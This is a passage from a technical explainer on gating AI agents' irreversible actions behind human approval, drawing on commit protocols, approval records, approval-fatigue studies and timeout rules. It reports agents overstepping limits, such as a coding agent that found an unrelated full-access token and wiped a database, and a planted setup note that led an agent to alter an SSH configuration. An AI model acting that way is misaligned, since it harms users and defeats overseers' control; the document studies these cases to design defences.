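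Atomix has no built-in check of whether a transaction makes sense, but it can run one supplied by the developer just before the commit. In a test with 22 invalid transactions, it committed all 22 without such a check and none with it. A person could be asked for approval at the same point, though Mohammadi and colleagues didn't test that. The reversible actions have already happened by then, so the person couldn't prevent them.

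Atomix then settles each side effect according to its class. On an abort, it cancels the early actions in reverse order of dependency, so nothing is removed while something else still depends on it. If a cancellation fails, Atomix reports the remaining effect to the operator.

### What the Atomix tests found

To test recovery, Mohammadi and colleagues used the retail part of τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, and made tool calls fail at random. Some calls failed before doing anything, and others took effect but lost their reply. At a fault rate of 30%, an agent running on GPT-4.1 with Atomix completed 57% of 30 tasks with no duplicate or leftover effects. The rate was between 0 and 7% with six alternatives, including sagas and no protection. Without faults, the agent completed 6 of 10 tasks, so the faults seem to have lowered its completion rate only slightly under Atomix.

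Checkpoint replay, which saves the state of the workflow and reruns it from the saved point after a failure, did almost as well as Atomix, at 53%. The difference was one task, and the two methods tied in a larger test of 114 runs, so the results don't show that Atomix recovers better.

The methods differed much more on emails. Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an email was due to go out but the transaction then aborted. Atomix sent none of these emails, checkpoint replay sent 200 because it repeated calls after failures and timeouts, and sagas sent 400. Every method delivered all 500 emails in a matching set of valid cases, so Atomix wasn't simply blocking every email.

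The saga figure is less informative about human approval than it seems. The cases covered five causes of an abort, and the saga sent every email in four of them. The exception was a veto by the check before the commit, which is the cause most like a person refusing approval.

Two older methods also let no emails through, but only after the developers adapted them to the email tool by hand, which took about 30 to 50 lines of code per tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues tested their own versions of all the competing methods, not finished products. The 30% fault rate was a stress test, well above what anyone should expect in normal use.

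The most useful result for anyone building an approval system may be that 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out when Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class. Atomix can't detect such a mistake, and a developer usually has to choose the class because many tools come with little information about their behavior. If an adapter lists too few resources, Atomix can miss a conflict and commit a payment based on old data, whereas listing too many only makes transactions wait longer than necessary. Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions both succeed, since it has to release them one after the other.

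### How Cordon checks a transaction as a whole

Atomix mainly controls when a set of actions may take effect, while *Cordon* focuses on whether the set is acceptable, because actions that look harmless one at a time can do damage together. In *Cordon*'s main example, an agent investigating an outage reads log files that contain an API key (a password for a software service). It then summarizes the logs and drafts a Slack message to the on-call team. The agent needs to read the logs and is expected to tell the team, but the message may reveal the key.

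In the prepare phase, Cordon puts file changes in shadow state and messages in the outbox. It also records which results the agent used to produce which others, so the Slack message stays linked to the logs even if the agent has rephrased everything in between. In the validate phase, Cordon examines the links, the staged changes, the pending messages and the agent's permissions together. It then either commits the transaction or aborts it. The paper states the condition for a commit like this:

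commit(*T*) ⇒ valid(*T*, *C*) ∧ staged(*E*) ∧ recoverable(*W*, *D*)

Here *T* is the transaction. *C* is the set of constraints at that moment, namely the user's current intent, the agent's authority, and the company's policy. *E* is the set of outside effects, all of which must still be pending. *W* and *D* are the local writes and deletions, which Cordon must still be able to reverse.

The formula's meaning depends mostly on the word "valid", which the paper defines with a list of rules, for example that nothing derived from a secret may reach an unauthorized destination. The formula is also only a one-way implication, so a system that always aborted would satisfy it, but would not satisfy the requirements for the database protocol.

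Shadow state helps with validation because it shows a command's effects. In one test, a setup note led the agent to run a routine-looking helper script, which added data to a configuration file for SSH, a program for logging in to other machines. The tool call didn't show this change. Cordon ran the script on the copy, found the changed file, and blocked the commit. A human reviewer would also benefit from seeing the changed file instead of the command.

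Cordon's developers tested it on 45 risky workflows, which they built by combining nine kinds of existing defense with five kinds of risk, such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. Without protection, the agent committed the harmful effect in all 45. Stand-ins for existing defenses, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, stopped 14, missed 26, and detected 5 only after the damage. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

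A test set like this can show that the mechanism catches the problems it was designed for and that simpler defenses can miss them, but not how often such problems arise in ordinary work or how Cordon would handle attacks devised by someone else. Because every workflow was harmful, a system that refused everything would also have scored 45 out of 45.

Tests on harmless tasks rule out that extreme. With Cordon, the agent scored 90% on τ-bench, compared with 87.5% without it, and it scored 100% either way on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. But these tasks weren't harmless versions of the 45 risky ones. A more demanding test would pair each risky workflow with a near-identical safe one, such as the same Slack message based on logs that contain no key. False alarms on the safe workflows would matter a great deal if each one sent a busy manager another request.

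### Database guarantees for the agent's own work

*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) adapts all four of the classic database guarantees to agents: atomicity (all or nothing), consistency (results that obey the rules), isolation (no interference between transactions) and durability (committed results survive a crash). Its version of atomicity covers the agent's reasoning and documents as well as its tool calls. If a required step fails, the system rolls back or compensates for recoverable effects, which don't include an email that has already been sent.

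A data-analysis agent built on these lines explores the data, runs code and validates the result, and it keeps failed attempts out of its files and memory. Staging of this kind can improve an agent's work as well as make it safer. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, while Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code scored 64.0% with the same underlying model. In one group of tasks, letting failed attempts stay in the files and memory lowered the score from 90.0% to 78.3%.

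However, the guarantees are weaker than their names suggest. The agent accepts a result based partly on a small language model's confidence in the code, so a wrong answer can still pass. A database would never commit a transfer based on a model's estimate that the balance was high enough. The experiments also involved no payments or messages, so they don't show whether the approach would prevent a harmful side effect.

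## What exactly does a yes permit?

When the finance manager approves the invoice payment at 15:20, the coordinator has to record her approval in a form the executor can check. A log line such as "payment approved by finance manager" is the simplest option, but it doesn't identify which payment she approved, or which version of it. The agent may have staged two payments to the same supplier, or changed this one while she was reading.

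*Guarded Commits* makes the same point with the log entry "Alice approved", which doesn't record what Alice reviewed, how the workflow got from there to the action, or which version of the company's policy applied.

What a yes permits mattered less before agents, because the approver often carried out the action too. A developer who approved a code change on GitHub typically also had the login used to merge it. Now an agent may have that login while the developer reviews the change somewhere else. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) audited ten agent runtimes in *Approve What, Exactly?* and found none that produces an approval record an outsider could verify.

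Payment law already deals with a simple version of this problem. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication*, a chapter of an EU regulation, requires payment providers to show the payer the amount and the payee and to tie the authentication code to both. Changing either voids the code. As worded, the rule for a batch of payments ties the code to the total and the list of payees, but not to how the total is split among them. An agent's action can have many more parts than an amount and a payee, so its approval record has to specify more.

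### The record for the invoice

An approval record identifies the action by its hash, a short string that software computes from the action's content. Changing even one character of the content produces a different hash. The software first puts the content in a standard form, so that a payment has the same hash whether its amount is written as 4200 or 4200.00.

The manager's record could look like this:

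| Field | Entry | Later change that voids the approval |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Hash of the sealed transaction: the ledger entry, the 4,200-euro transfer and the email | A different amount, account number or email text, or an added side effect |
| Evidence shown | Hashes of the invoice, the order and the check results on her screen | The supplier sends a corrected invoice |
| State relied on | Invoice unpaid, supplier approved | A colleague pays by hand, or the company blocks the supplier |
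| Policy | Payment rules, version 12: one signature up to 5,000 euros | The company lowers the limit to 4,000 euros |
| Approver | The finance manager, with proof of her identity and role | She withdraws her approval or loses the authority to give it |
| Decision | Pay this invoice; yes at 15:20, no edits | None, because a new decision gets its own record |
| Expiry | 17:00 | The deadline passes |
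| Permitted uses | One | The coordinator commits the transaction |

The record expires at 17:00 because the late fee applies from then on and 4,200 euros would no longer settle the bill. Unrelated changes shouldn't void it, because if the record depended on the state of the whole ledger, the manager would get another request after any bookkeeping entry.

The decision field specifies what kind of approval she gave. *Beyond Object Validation* (2026), a paper on checking agents' work before release, describes two separate approvals, one for checking a report's formulas and one for authorizing someone to send it, because they cover different risks. Likewise, a manager who confirms that an invoice is correct hasn't necessarily agreed to pay it today.

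*ZeroGate* (2026) describes signed passes for agents' actions. If a change alters the action's hash, the agent needs a new pass, even when the change favors the company, such as writing a smaller file than the one approved. According to the paper, a matching hash shows that the action is the same but not who approved it. A signature shows who issued the pass, though the decision may still have been unsound.

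To enforce single use, the software must mark the approval as used before the action has any external effect. *Beyond Approved Actions* does this in one indivisible step, so two processes can't both use the same approval, and a crash afterwards doesn't make it available again. Retrying a payment after a crash is a separate problem. All executors also need to check the same list of used approvals. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), an individual's proposal that the IETF, a standards body, hasn't adopted, notes that a receipt alone can't prove that no other executor has used it.

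Pang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loop Engineering*, combine most of these checks in one formula:

valid(*r*, *G*) ⇔ trusted(*r*.actor) ∧ *r*.target = target(*G*) ∧ *r*.version = *H*(*G*) ∧ allowed(*r*.action, *r*.scope) ∧ ¬*r*.consumed ∧ fresh(*r*, *G*)

Here *r* is the approval record, *G* is the current state of the software project, and *H*(*G*) is the exact version of the code. The approval counts only if a trusted person gave it for this target and this version, the action is within the approval's scope, and nobody has used the approval yet. "Fresh" means the approval hasn't expired and no other event has voided it.

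Pang and colleagues use this test at MewDesign, a company that sells an AI design product. In one case, a person approved a version of the code for testing, and a review then led to a new version. The software voided the approval and the old test results. About an hour later it stopped again, because the required automatic checks still referred to an earlier state of the code. Earlier in the same case, a reviewer had answered with the approval phrase plus extra text. The software didn't accept this, and the exact phrase arrived about two hours later. The delay was annoying, but software that accepts extra text with an approval has to interpret that text. A single case can't show how often the checks would fail.

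An exact record of a command can still miss some of its effects. In *Beyond Approved Actions*, an application approves marking an invoice as paid, but a rule inside the database also creates a notification that nobody approved. The paper's system, EffectMatch, compares the approved changes with the actual ones, where possible before they become permanent. On twelve business tasks, it accepted every correct run and rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault. The invoice record could likewise state that one ledger entry goes from unpaid to paid and nothing else changes.

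### Four conditions for acting on an approval

*Guarded Commits* turns the approval record into a test that the executor applies just before an irreversible action. The main example is an agent that proposes a code change. A reviewer reads the change, the test results and the repository's policies, and the executor then merges the code. The design keeps all approval records in a store that allows additions but no changes. The executor merges the code only if four conditions hold:

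1. Every path through the workflow to the merge passes an approval step of the right kind, and the workflow actually completed that step on the path it took.
2. The reviewer decided under the policy version, and with the set of earlier approval records, that the transaction fixed at its start.
3. The code to merge has the same hash as the code in the approval record.
4. If the decision comes from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, the software has checked that it applies and written a new record.

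If a condition fails, the executor does nothing and the workflow goes back for another check or a new review.

The condition on paths matters when a workflow has branches. Suppose a company wants the finance manager to approve ordinary payments and the treasurer to approve payments to new bank accounts. A validator checks the plan for any branch that could send a payment without the right approval. Before the payment goes out, the executor also checks which branch the workflow took, so the manager's yes can't release a payment to a new account. The runtime supplies the record of the path, or the validator reconstructs it from signed entries. The language model never supplies this record, for the same reason that the agent has no vote in the invoice example.

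This check requires a finite plan without loops, so developers must write out retry loops as a fixed number of steps. That suits a payment workflow better than an agent that chooses each step as it goes. The invoice example needs less planning because every payment goes through one coordinator, which lists the required voters at the start.

Fixing the policy at the start makes it possible to reconstruct later which rules applied. But if the company lowers its single-signature limit at 15:00, the transaction opened at 14:05 continues under the old limit. For payments, it would be safer to abort and start again under the new rules, as the invoice record above requires.

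### Approving with changes

A reviewer may want to approve an action after a small correction. Suppose the manager notices that the email addresses the supplier by the wrong name. If she tells the agent to fix the name and send the email, the agent writes a new version that she hasn't seen.

*Guarded Commits* avoids this by storing three hashes, *H*_pre, *H*_Δ and *H*_post, which identify the original content, the reviewer's edit and the result. Ordinary software applies the edit, so the same original and edit always give the same result. The software stores the record only after applying the edit. The executor may use only the result, and any further change voids the approval. The record also preserves what the reviewer corrected, which can help developers find mistakes that the agent keeps making.

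Editing the email affects nothing else in the transaction. But if the manager changes the amount to 4,100 euros, the ledger and payment software have voted on the old figure, and the email may mention the old figure too. The coordinator should abort the transaction, stage a new one, and show her the new version.

### Why the executor holds the credential

An approval record can't restrain an agent that has the bank login, and the agent may find the login without anyone deliberately providing it. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent ran into a login problem during a routine task, searched unrelated files, and found a token with full access.

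A company could give its agent a token with fewer permissions. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that this assumes limits on what a model can do with such a token, and models are getting more capable. In Anthropic's hosted service, the tokens for custom tools stay in a vault outside the environment where the model's code runs. When the model calls such a tool, a proxy fetches the token and makes the call. The proxy would be a sensible place to check approvals, though Anthropic doesn't describe it as doing so.

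*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) sets out the checks for a component that holds the key to a cryptocurrency account. Before signing a transaction, the component verifies the signature on the approval, confirms that the approval is meant for it and hasn't expired, and recomputes the transaction's hash. An agent therefore can't get approval for a harmless transaction and then substitute another. The approver in this design is policy software, but the component could make the same checks on a person's approval.

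*Agenra* (2026) presents a language for authorizing agents' actions and proves that, under its assumptions, every protected action has passed the ordinary policy checks and used up a single-use approval for exactly that operation and those arguments. One assumption is that every protected action goes through the monitor that checks approvals. Keeping the credential away from the agent helps make that assumption true in practice.

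### Using the same yes again

Asking about every repeated action would be tedious, so many products let people approve future actions as well. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys 15 production systems that ask for approval while an agent is running. The most common kind of request is a yes-or-no question with an option to remember the answer, and each remembered yes adds to what the agent may do without asking again.

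How long a yes lasts can vary even within one product. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a remembered yes lasts until the end of the session for file edits but permanently for a shell command in a given project. The prompt for `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, includes an option to stop asking about `npm test *`, which also covers the command with extra text added.

Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) compares three widths for a standing permission: the exact command, every command that starts the same way, or the whole tool. The software should show what the permission covers before saving it, and save it where the model can't write, or the model could give itself more permissions. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends limiting each permission to a specific command, type of argument or resource, and making it revocable. For riskier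 operations, AWS advises asking for confirmation at regular intervals or not allowing standing permissions at all.

A standing permission and a specific approval need different records. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for how agents prove their identity, uses one flag for an action within limits a person has set and another for an action a person has specifically approved. If the manager allowed all payments of up to 500 euros to a supplier, the record of a 300-euro payment shouldn't show that she reviewed the payment itself. She would also need to limit the total, or the agent could make twenty such payments in an afternoon.

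*Guarded Commits* allows a narrower kind of reuse, in which an earlier decision applies to a new case if the policy version matches, the two contexts are identical after the software puts them in a standard form, and the earlier reviewer still has the necessary authority. The software then writes a new record that points to the original decision. A reused decision can't itself be reused, so every reuse traces back to a decision by a person or by an automatic rule that the policy allows.

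Reusing an earlier yes can work for an identical code change with identical test results. Reusing one to pay the invoice would be dangerous, because a second request with the same invoice number, amount and account is probably a duplicate. The earlier yes may also have been careless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue or deadline pressure.

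### What happened on recorded decisions

*Guarded Commits* tests this kind of reuse on 271,035 records from public datasets of code changes written by agents, machine translations that people corrected before publication, and suggestions from a writing assistant. For each record, the researchers checked whether an earlier decision could have replaced the human review and whether that decision matched the reviewer's actual one. They then added automatic rules for code changes and translations.

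| Task | Records | Reviews avoided by reuse | Disagreement | Reviews avoided with rules added | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | 33,056 | 0.9% | 0.04% | 8.5% | 0.1% |
| Translation | 236,532 | 16.8% | 5.3% | 25.0% | 10.6% |
| Writing help | 1,447 | 72.0% | 27.6% | 72.0% | 27.6% |

The disagreement figures are shares of all records, so they make reuse look more reliable than it was. Among the avoided reviews, reuse disagreed with the recorded decision about 4% of the time for code, 32% for translation and 38% for writing help.

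The difference probably depends a lot on what the software compared. It compared the policy version for all three tasks. For code, it also compared the repository, the change itself and the test results. For translation, it also compared the source text and the languages, but not the machine's draft. For writing help, it also compared the preceding text and the prompt template, but not the suggestion. Leaving out the draft or the suggestion is a bit like reusing the approval of an invoice because the supplier is the same, without checking the amount. But disagreement doesn't necessarily mean that the reused decision was wrong, since two reasonable people can edit the same sentence differently.

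The added disagreement on translations came from a single rule, which skipped review for short texts from subject areas considered low-risk if they passed terminology and structure checks. It avoided another 8.2% of all reviews but added 5.2 percentage points of disagreement, so about 63% of the reviews it skipped would have ended differently. The researchers could trace the problem because each decision record identified the rule used.

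They also searched for patterns in the 25,004 avoided translation reviews where reuse or the rule disagreed with the person. In 3,444 of these reviews, they found problems that the rule's checks couldn't detect. People had mostly smoothed awkward wording or moved phrases, and in 145 cases they had changed a specialist term. The other 86% remain unexplained, and nobody checked the labels by hand. The rule for code skipped review of changes that affected only documentation and added very little disagreement.

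The public records don't include proof of the reviewers' authority. The reuse figures therefore measure how often similar cases came up. A system that also checked authority might have allowed less reuse.

A separate test checked the condition on paths using 999 artificial plans. Some were correct, and others had a missing approval step, the wrong kind of step, or a step that covered only some branches. The validator classified all 999 correctly. This is good evidence that the algorithm works on the faults it was designed to find, but the test didn't examine whether an agent could get around the executor.

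The researchers concede that a valid record doesn't make the decision right. If the manager approves a convincing fake invoice, all four conditions can hold and the money still goes to a fraudster. They also haven't compared the design with a live approval system, such as GitHub's merge protections, and they expect it to add little where a company already has equivalent records and checks.

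## How often should the person be asked, and how reliable is the answer?

Unlike a bank's software, a person can vote yes without checking anything. Whether she checks seems to depend on how many questions she gets and what each one shows her.

### Do people check what they approve?

Browser designers faced this problem before AI agents existed. Akhawe and Felt, in *Alice in Warningland* (2013), observed over 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked through a tenth of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings, a quarter of Chrome's, and a third of Firefox's warnings about insecure connections. The warnings worked better than many experts had assumed. Akhawe and Felt still recommended limiting how many warnings people see, according to CRN's *Google Chrome Users May Suffer From Attack Warning Fatigue*.

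People who use coding agents approve almost everything. Users accepted 93% of prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so these figures alone don't show that users are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex, of which 720 needed permission because they went beyond the sandbox, the restricted area where the agent may act freely. An automated reviewer approved 713 of them, or 99%.

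A better test is to plant a bad request and see who stops it. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

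The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative, an automated check that blocked 937 of the same commands. But even if people at work caught three times as many commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half.

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said the same, so careful review of the code doesn't reliably mean careful review of the agent's actions. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who hadn't, even after the researchers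 adjusted for agent use.

Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent's work. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, while the share of defects they found varied a lot. Asking the finance manager whether she is sure would therefore add little.

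Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking.

Some of these users still supervise the agent by interrupting it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting works well for a code change the user can revert, but it comes too late for a bank transfer.

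### One question per call or one per transaction

Most coding agents ask for approval one tool call at a time. This is easy to build because a developer only has to mark which tools need approval. Each question is short, and the person can reject one action without holding up the others. The person also sees the actual arguments, such as the account number. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents, points out that someone who approves only a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a detail like this.

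The main weakness of human approval is that the reviewer lacks context. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, most approval prompts in production systems show a raw command on a single line. *Cordon* argues more generally that no person or program can reliably tell a safe history from a harmful one if the two look identical to them. In its Slack example, a reviewer who sees only the message can't know whether it draws on the logs that contain the API key, however closely she reads it.

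With staging, the runtime can ask once about the whole transaction. The finance manager then sees the ledger entry, the transfer and the email together, and can notice that the amounts in the email and the transfer differ. She also answers one question instead of three.

There is some evidence that people take larger questions more seriously. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is unsafe. The comparison shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangerous actions.

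People can also miss mistakes when one question covers several actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that people who reviewed a long list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A request that covers three actions therefore needs to summarize them well and make the full history available.

*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes software that schedules checks during an agent's task to minimize the expected total time. If an agent has a 90% chance of getting each step right, it has only about a 35% chance of getting ten in a row right (0.9¹⁰). Checking every step takes too long, but checking only at the end can mean searching through all ten steps for the first error and then repeating everything after it. The software estimates how long the checking, searching and repeating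 would take, and uses those estimates to choose checkpoints between these two extremes.

In a test with 48 people on shopping, image editing and a cooking game, checking at chosen points during the task cut the average time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and each check took 38% less time. The checkpoints cut task time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it slightly when the error came late. One participant complained about having only a final check: "I don't know which step to check."

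Zhou and colleagues measured time in tasks where the agent could simply redo a bad step. Their results support checking with the person early in a long task, for example by asking a traveler to confirm the dates before the agent looks for flights and hotels. But confirming the dates shouldn't count as permission to pay. The traveler still needs to see the complete transaction before approving payment.

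Asking fewer questions doesn't by itself make the answers better. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. People who were asked about every action blocked 59.6% of these. Another group first set general rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, which cut the average number of questions from 18 to 10.9. But this group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower, mostly because its members approved the overreaching actions when asked.

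Setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risks, though Yan didn't test this. The experiment also removed some questions without adding context to the rest, so it doesn't show how well people would judge a whole transaction. None of these studies directly compares how many harmful actions people catch when asked about each call with how many they catch when asked about each transaction.

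### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose a company's agents make 200 requests a week, each for one action, and 1% of the actions are wrong. A reviewer who catches half of the wrong actions lets through an average of one a week. If staging groups the same actions into 20 requests and the reviewer then catches 80% of the wrong ones, the average falls to 0.4 a week.

In general, with *w* wrong actions and a catch rate of *c*,

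expected number let through = *w* × (1 − *c*).

The formula doesn't include the number of requests, so grouping them helps only if it raises the catch rate. Here, grouping would let more wrong actions through if the catch rate fell below 50%. At exactly 50%, the reviewer would let one wrong action through with or without grouping.

Grouping actions into fewer requests gives the reviewer more time for each one. If she has 100 minutes a week, she can spend 30 seconds on each of 200 requests or five minutes on each of 20. Whether five minutes is enough depends on how much each request contains. Ten related changes to one customer's order may be easy to judge together, but ten unrelated invoices still have to be checked separately.

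Grouping unrelated actions also means that rejecting a request holds up the correct actions in it. If each request covers ten actions and the week's two wrong ones are in different requests, a reviewer who catches 80% of wrong actions rejects an average of 1.6 requests a week, which holds up 14.4 correct actions. If both wrong actions are in the same request and she either catches both or misses both, the expected number let through is still 0.4, but there is a one-in-five chance that she approves both at once.

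A company should therefore group actions only if they need to succeed or fail together, as the manager's payment, ledger entry and email do. Ten invoices from different suppliers should each get a separate decision, though the software could show them on one page.

The company also needs to measure its own catch rate. At the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's test, about 1.7 of the two wrong actions would get through on average, and no one could tell from the approval log. A second person could recheck a random sample of approved actions, with extra attention to the payments, to estimate how many errors the first reviewer missed.

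### Which actions need a person at all

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to save them for actions that matter. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. In the invoice company, they might look like this:

| Tier | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The agent acts without asking | Reading an invoice, drafting an email |
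| Notify | The agent acts and tells the manager | Correcting the category of an expense in the ledger |
| Approve | The agent waits for a yes | Sending a transfer or an email to a supplier |

A transaction should take the strictest tier of any of its parts. On its own, marking an invoice as paid might need only a notification, but it needs approval when the same transaction includes a transfer.

Sorting actions into tiers by reversibility could remove most of the questions put to the person. Claude classified a sample of nearly a million tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface and judged only 0.8% of them irreversible. Software work accounted for almost half of the sample, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mostly pays bills or writes to customers.

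Reversibility alone isn't enough to choose a tier, because some actions are serious even though they change nothing. Reading a confidential file leaves the file intact, but the disclosure to the agent can't be undone. In the survey behind *Let the Agent Do It?*, 61.7% of the respondents who answered questions about permissions said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But an irreversible three-euro parking payment may not be worth the manager's attention.

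The company should probably set the tiers itself. Yan's participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This is understandable, since people can't foresee every case, but it means the agent would still ask most of its questions.

An automated reviewer can help with actions that fall between the tiers. Codex's reviewer rejected seven of the 720 actions it examined. In four of those cases the agent found a safer way to continue, so only three reached the user. The reviewer should also have a veto over the highest tier, because it is unlikely to get tired. In Anthropic's test, people caught six dangerous commands that the automated check had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 143 for people alone.

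Despite those numbers, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The commands in its test were obviously dangerous, which made them easier for an automated check to catch. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, often because it misjudged what the user had agreed to. The finance manager also knows things that no check can look up, such as that she is disputing this invoice with the supplier. Her review is useful if she gets few enough requests to read them.

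### What a good request shows

An approval request has to include the information a person needs to find an error. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a prompt for `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. Prompts that showed a command but not its effect on files contributed to the problem in 31 of the 290 reports. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several risky types of action without close review.

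For the invoice, the request could begin with four items:

| Item | What the manager sees |
|---|---|
| Exact change | Transfer 4,200 euros, mark the invoice as paid, and send the email shown below |
| Target | The supplier's name and account number, and whether they match the file |
| What cannot be undone | The transfer and the email |
| Deadline | 17:00, after which an 84-euro late fee applies |

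Below these, the software should put the invoice and the order side by side, with any differences marked. It should also show anything unusual there, such as a first payment to a new account. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 63.6% of respondents said they check unexpected requests more carefully, but the manager may not realize a request is unusual unless the software points it out.

AWS also recommends including the agent's reasoning and past actions, which can help but shouldn't come first. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from the input to its automated check, so that they can't lead the check to a bad decision. A person still needs some explanation, if only to know why the agent proposes paying today. The request should label this explanation as the agent's and separate it from facts that other software has confirmed.

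An approval request should show both the deadline and the cost of missing it. A manager who opens the request at 16:55 and sees only "answer by 17:00" may approve it without looking at the order. If she can also see that waiting costs 84 euros, she can decide whether to pay that for more time to check a 4,200-euro transfer.

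## What should happen when the person does not answer?

The finance manager may be in a meeting or on a plane, or the request may never have reached her. The coordinator cannot distinguish these cases, because in each one it receives no vote. What it may do next depends on the state of the transaction.

### A timeout rule for each state

*Distributed Recovery* identifies three points in two-phase commit where a machine waits for a message. A participant waiting for the coordinator's first message and a coordinator waiting for votes can both abort when time runs out. According to *Distributed Commit*, a section of a database textbook, the coordinator treats a participant that doesn't answer as if it had voted no. Only a participant that has already voted yes has to keep waiting for the coordinator's decision.

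The manager is a voter, so her silence falls under the coordinator's rule:

| State | What the coordinator is waiting for | What it does when time runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Votes from the software | Aborts |
| Staged | The principal's answer | Aborts |
| Approved | Its own final check, or the time set for the action | Aborts only if the approval record has expired |
| Releasing | Confirmations from outside services | Keeps pursuing them, and never aborts |
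| Outcome unknown | Evidence of what happened | Keeps looking for it, and never aborts |

The coordinator should cancel the timer for the manager's answer when it stores the approval record, because the timer has no purpose once she has answered. Gray and Lamport let the coordinator abort at any time before it commits, so it could in principle abort an approved transaction because a timer ran out. But a commit protocol must also commit when every vote is yes and nothing has failed.

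If her approval is meant to expire, the record must state when, so that she knows what she is agreeing to. The invoice record expires at 17:00, and after that the coordinator has no approval to act on.

The software participants do not get their own timers. The ledger software staged its entry at 14:07, and it must not drop the entry at 16:00 because it has received no message, since the coordinator might be about to commit.

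### Presumed abort

*Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck, 1986) describes a protocol called presumed abort, designed for an experimental IBM database. If a participant asks about a transaction and the coordinator finds no record of a decision, the coordinator always answers "abort".

The presumption of abort is safe because the coordinator stores a commit entry before it sends the decision to anyone, and keeps the information until every participant that voted yes has acknowledged the commit. A participant acknowledges only after storing the decision itself, so it never has to ask again. If a participant still asks for the outcome and the coordinator has no commit entry, the coordinator never decided to commit. The rule also saves work, since the coordinator can discard its information about an aborted transaction without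 collecting acknowledgements.

In an approval system, the executor acts only on a commit entry and otherwise does nothing, so it doesn't have to work out whether the manager refused, her answer got lost or the coordinator crashed.

Mohan and colleagues also built the opposite protocol, presumed commit, because they expected most transactions to commit. Under presumed commit, the coordinator treats a missing record of its decision as a commit, but it still aborts if a vote is missing. The protocol is therefore not a precedent for treating a person's silence as a yes, even though people approve most of what agents ask for.

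Presumed commit also requires the coordinator to store the list of participants before it asks for any votes, so that after a crash it can tell them all about the abort. Otherwise, the coordinator could crash after one participant had voted yes, abort the transaction on restart and forget it. When that participant later asked about the transaction, the coordinator would answer "commit".

Database coordinators abort every undecided transaction after a restart, which loses little work when votes take milliseconds. This doesn't suit human approval, because every server restart would cancel all the requests people hadn't yet answered. Temporal's *Human-in-the-loop AI agent*, a sample program for software that keeps long processes running through crashes, uses a timer that survives the interruption, so the person keeps the time she had left to answer. A coordinator that resumes waiting after a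 restart must also store each abort durably, or it could mistake a request that had already timed out for one still pending.

### The late yes

Suppose the manager has until 16:58 to answer. She taps yes one second before the deadline, and her answer reaches the coordinator just as the timer runs out.

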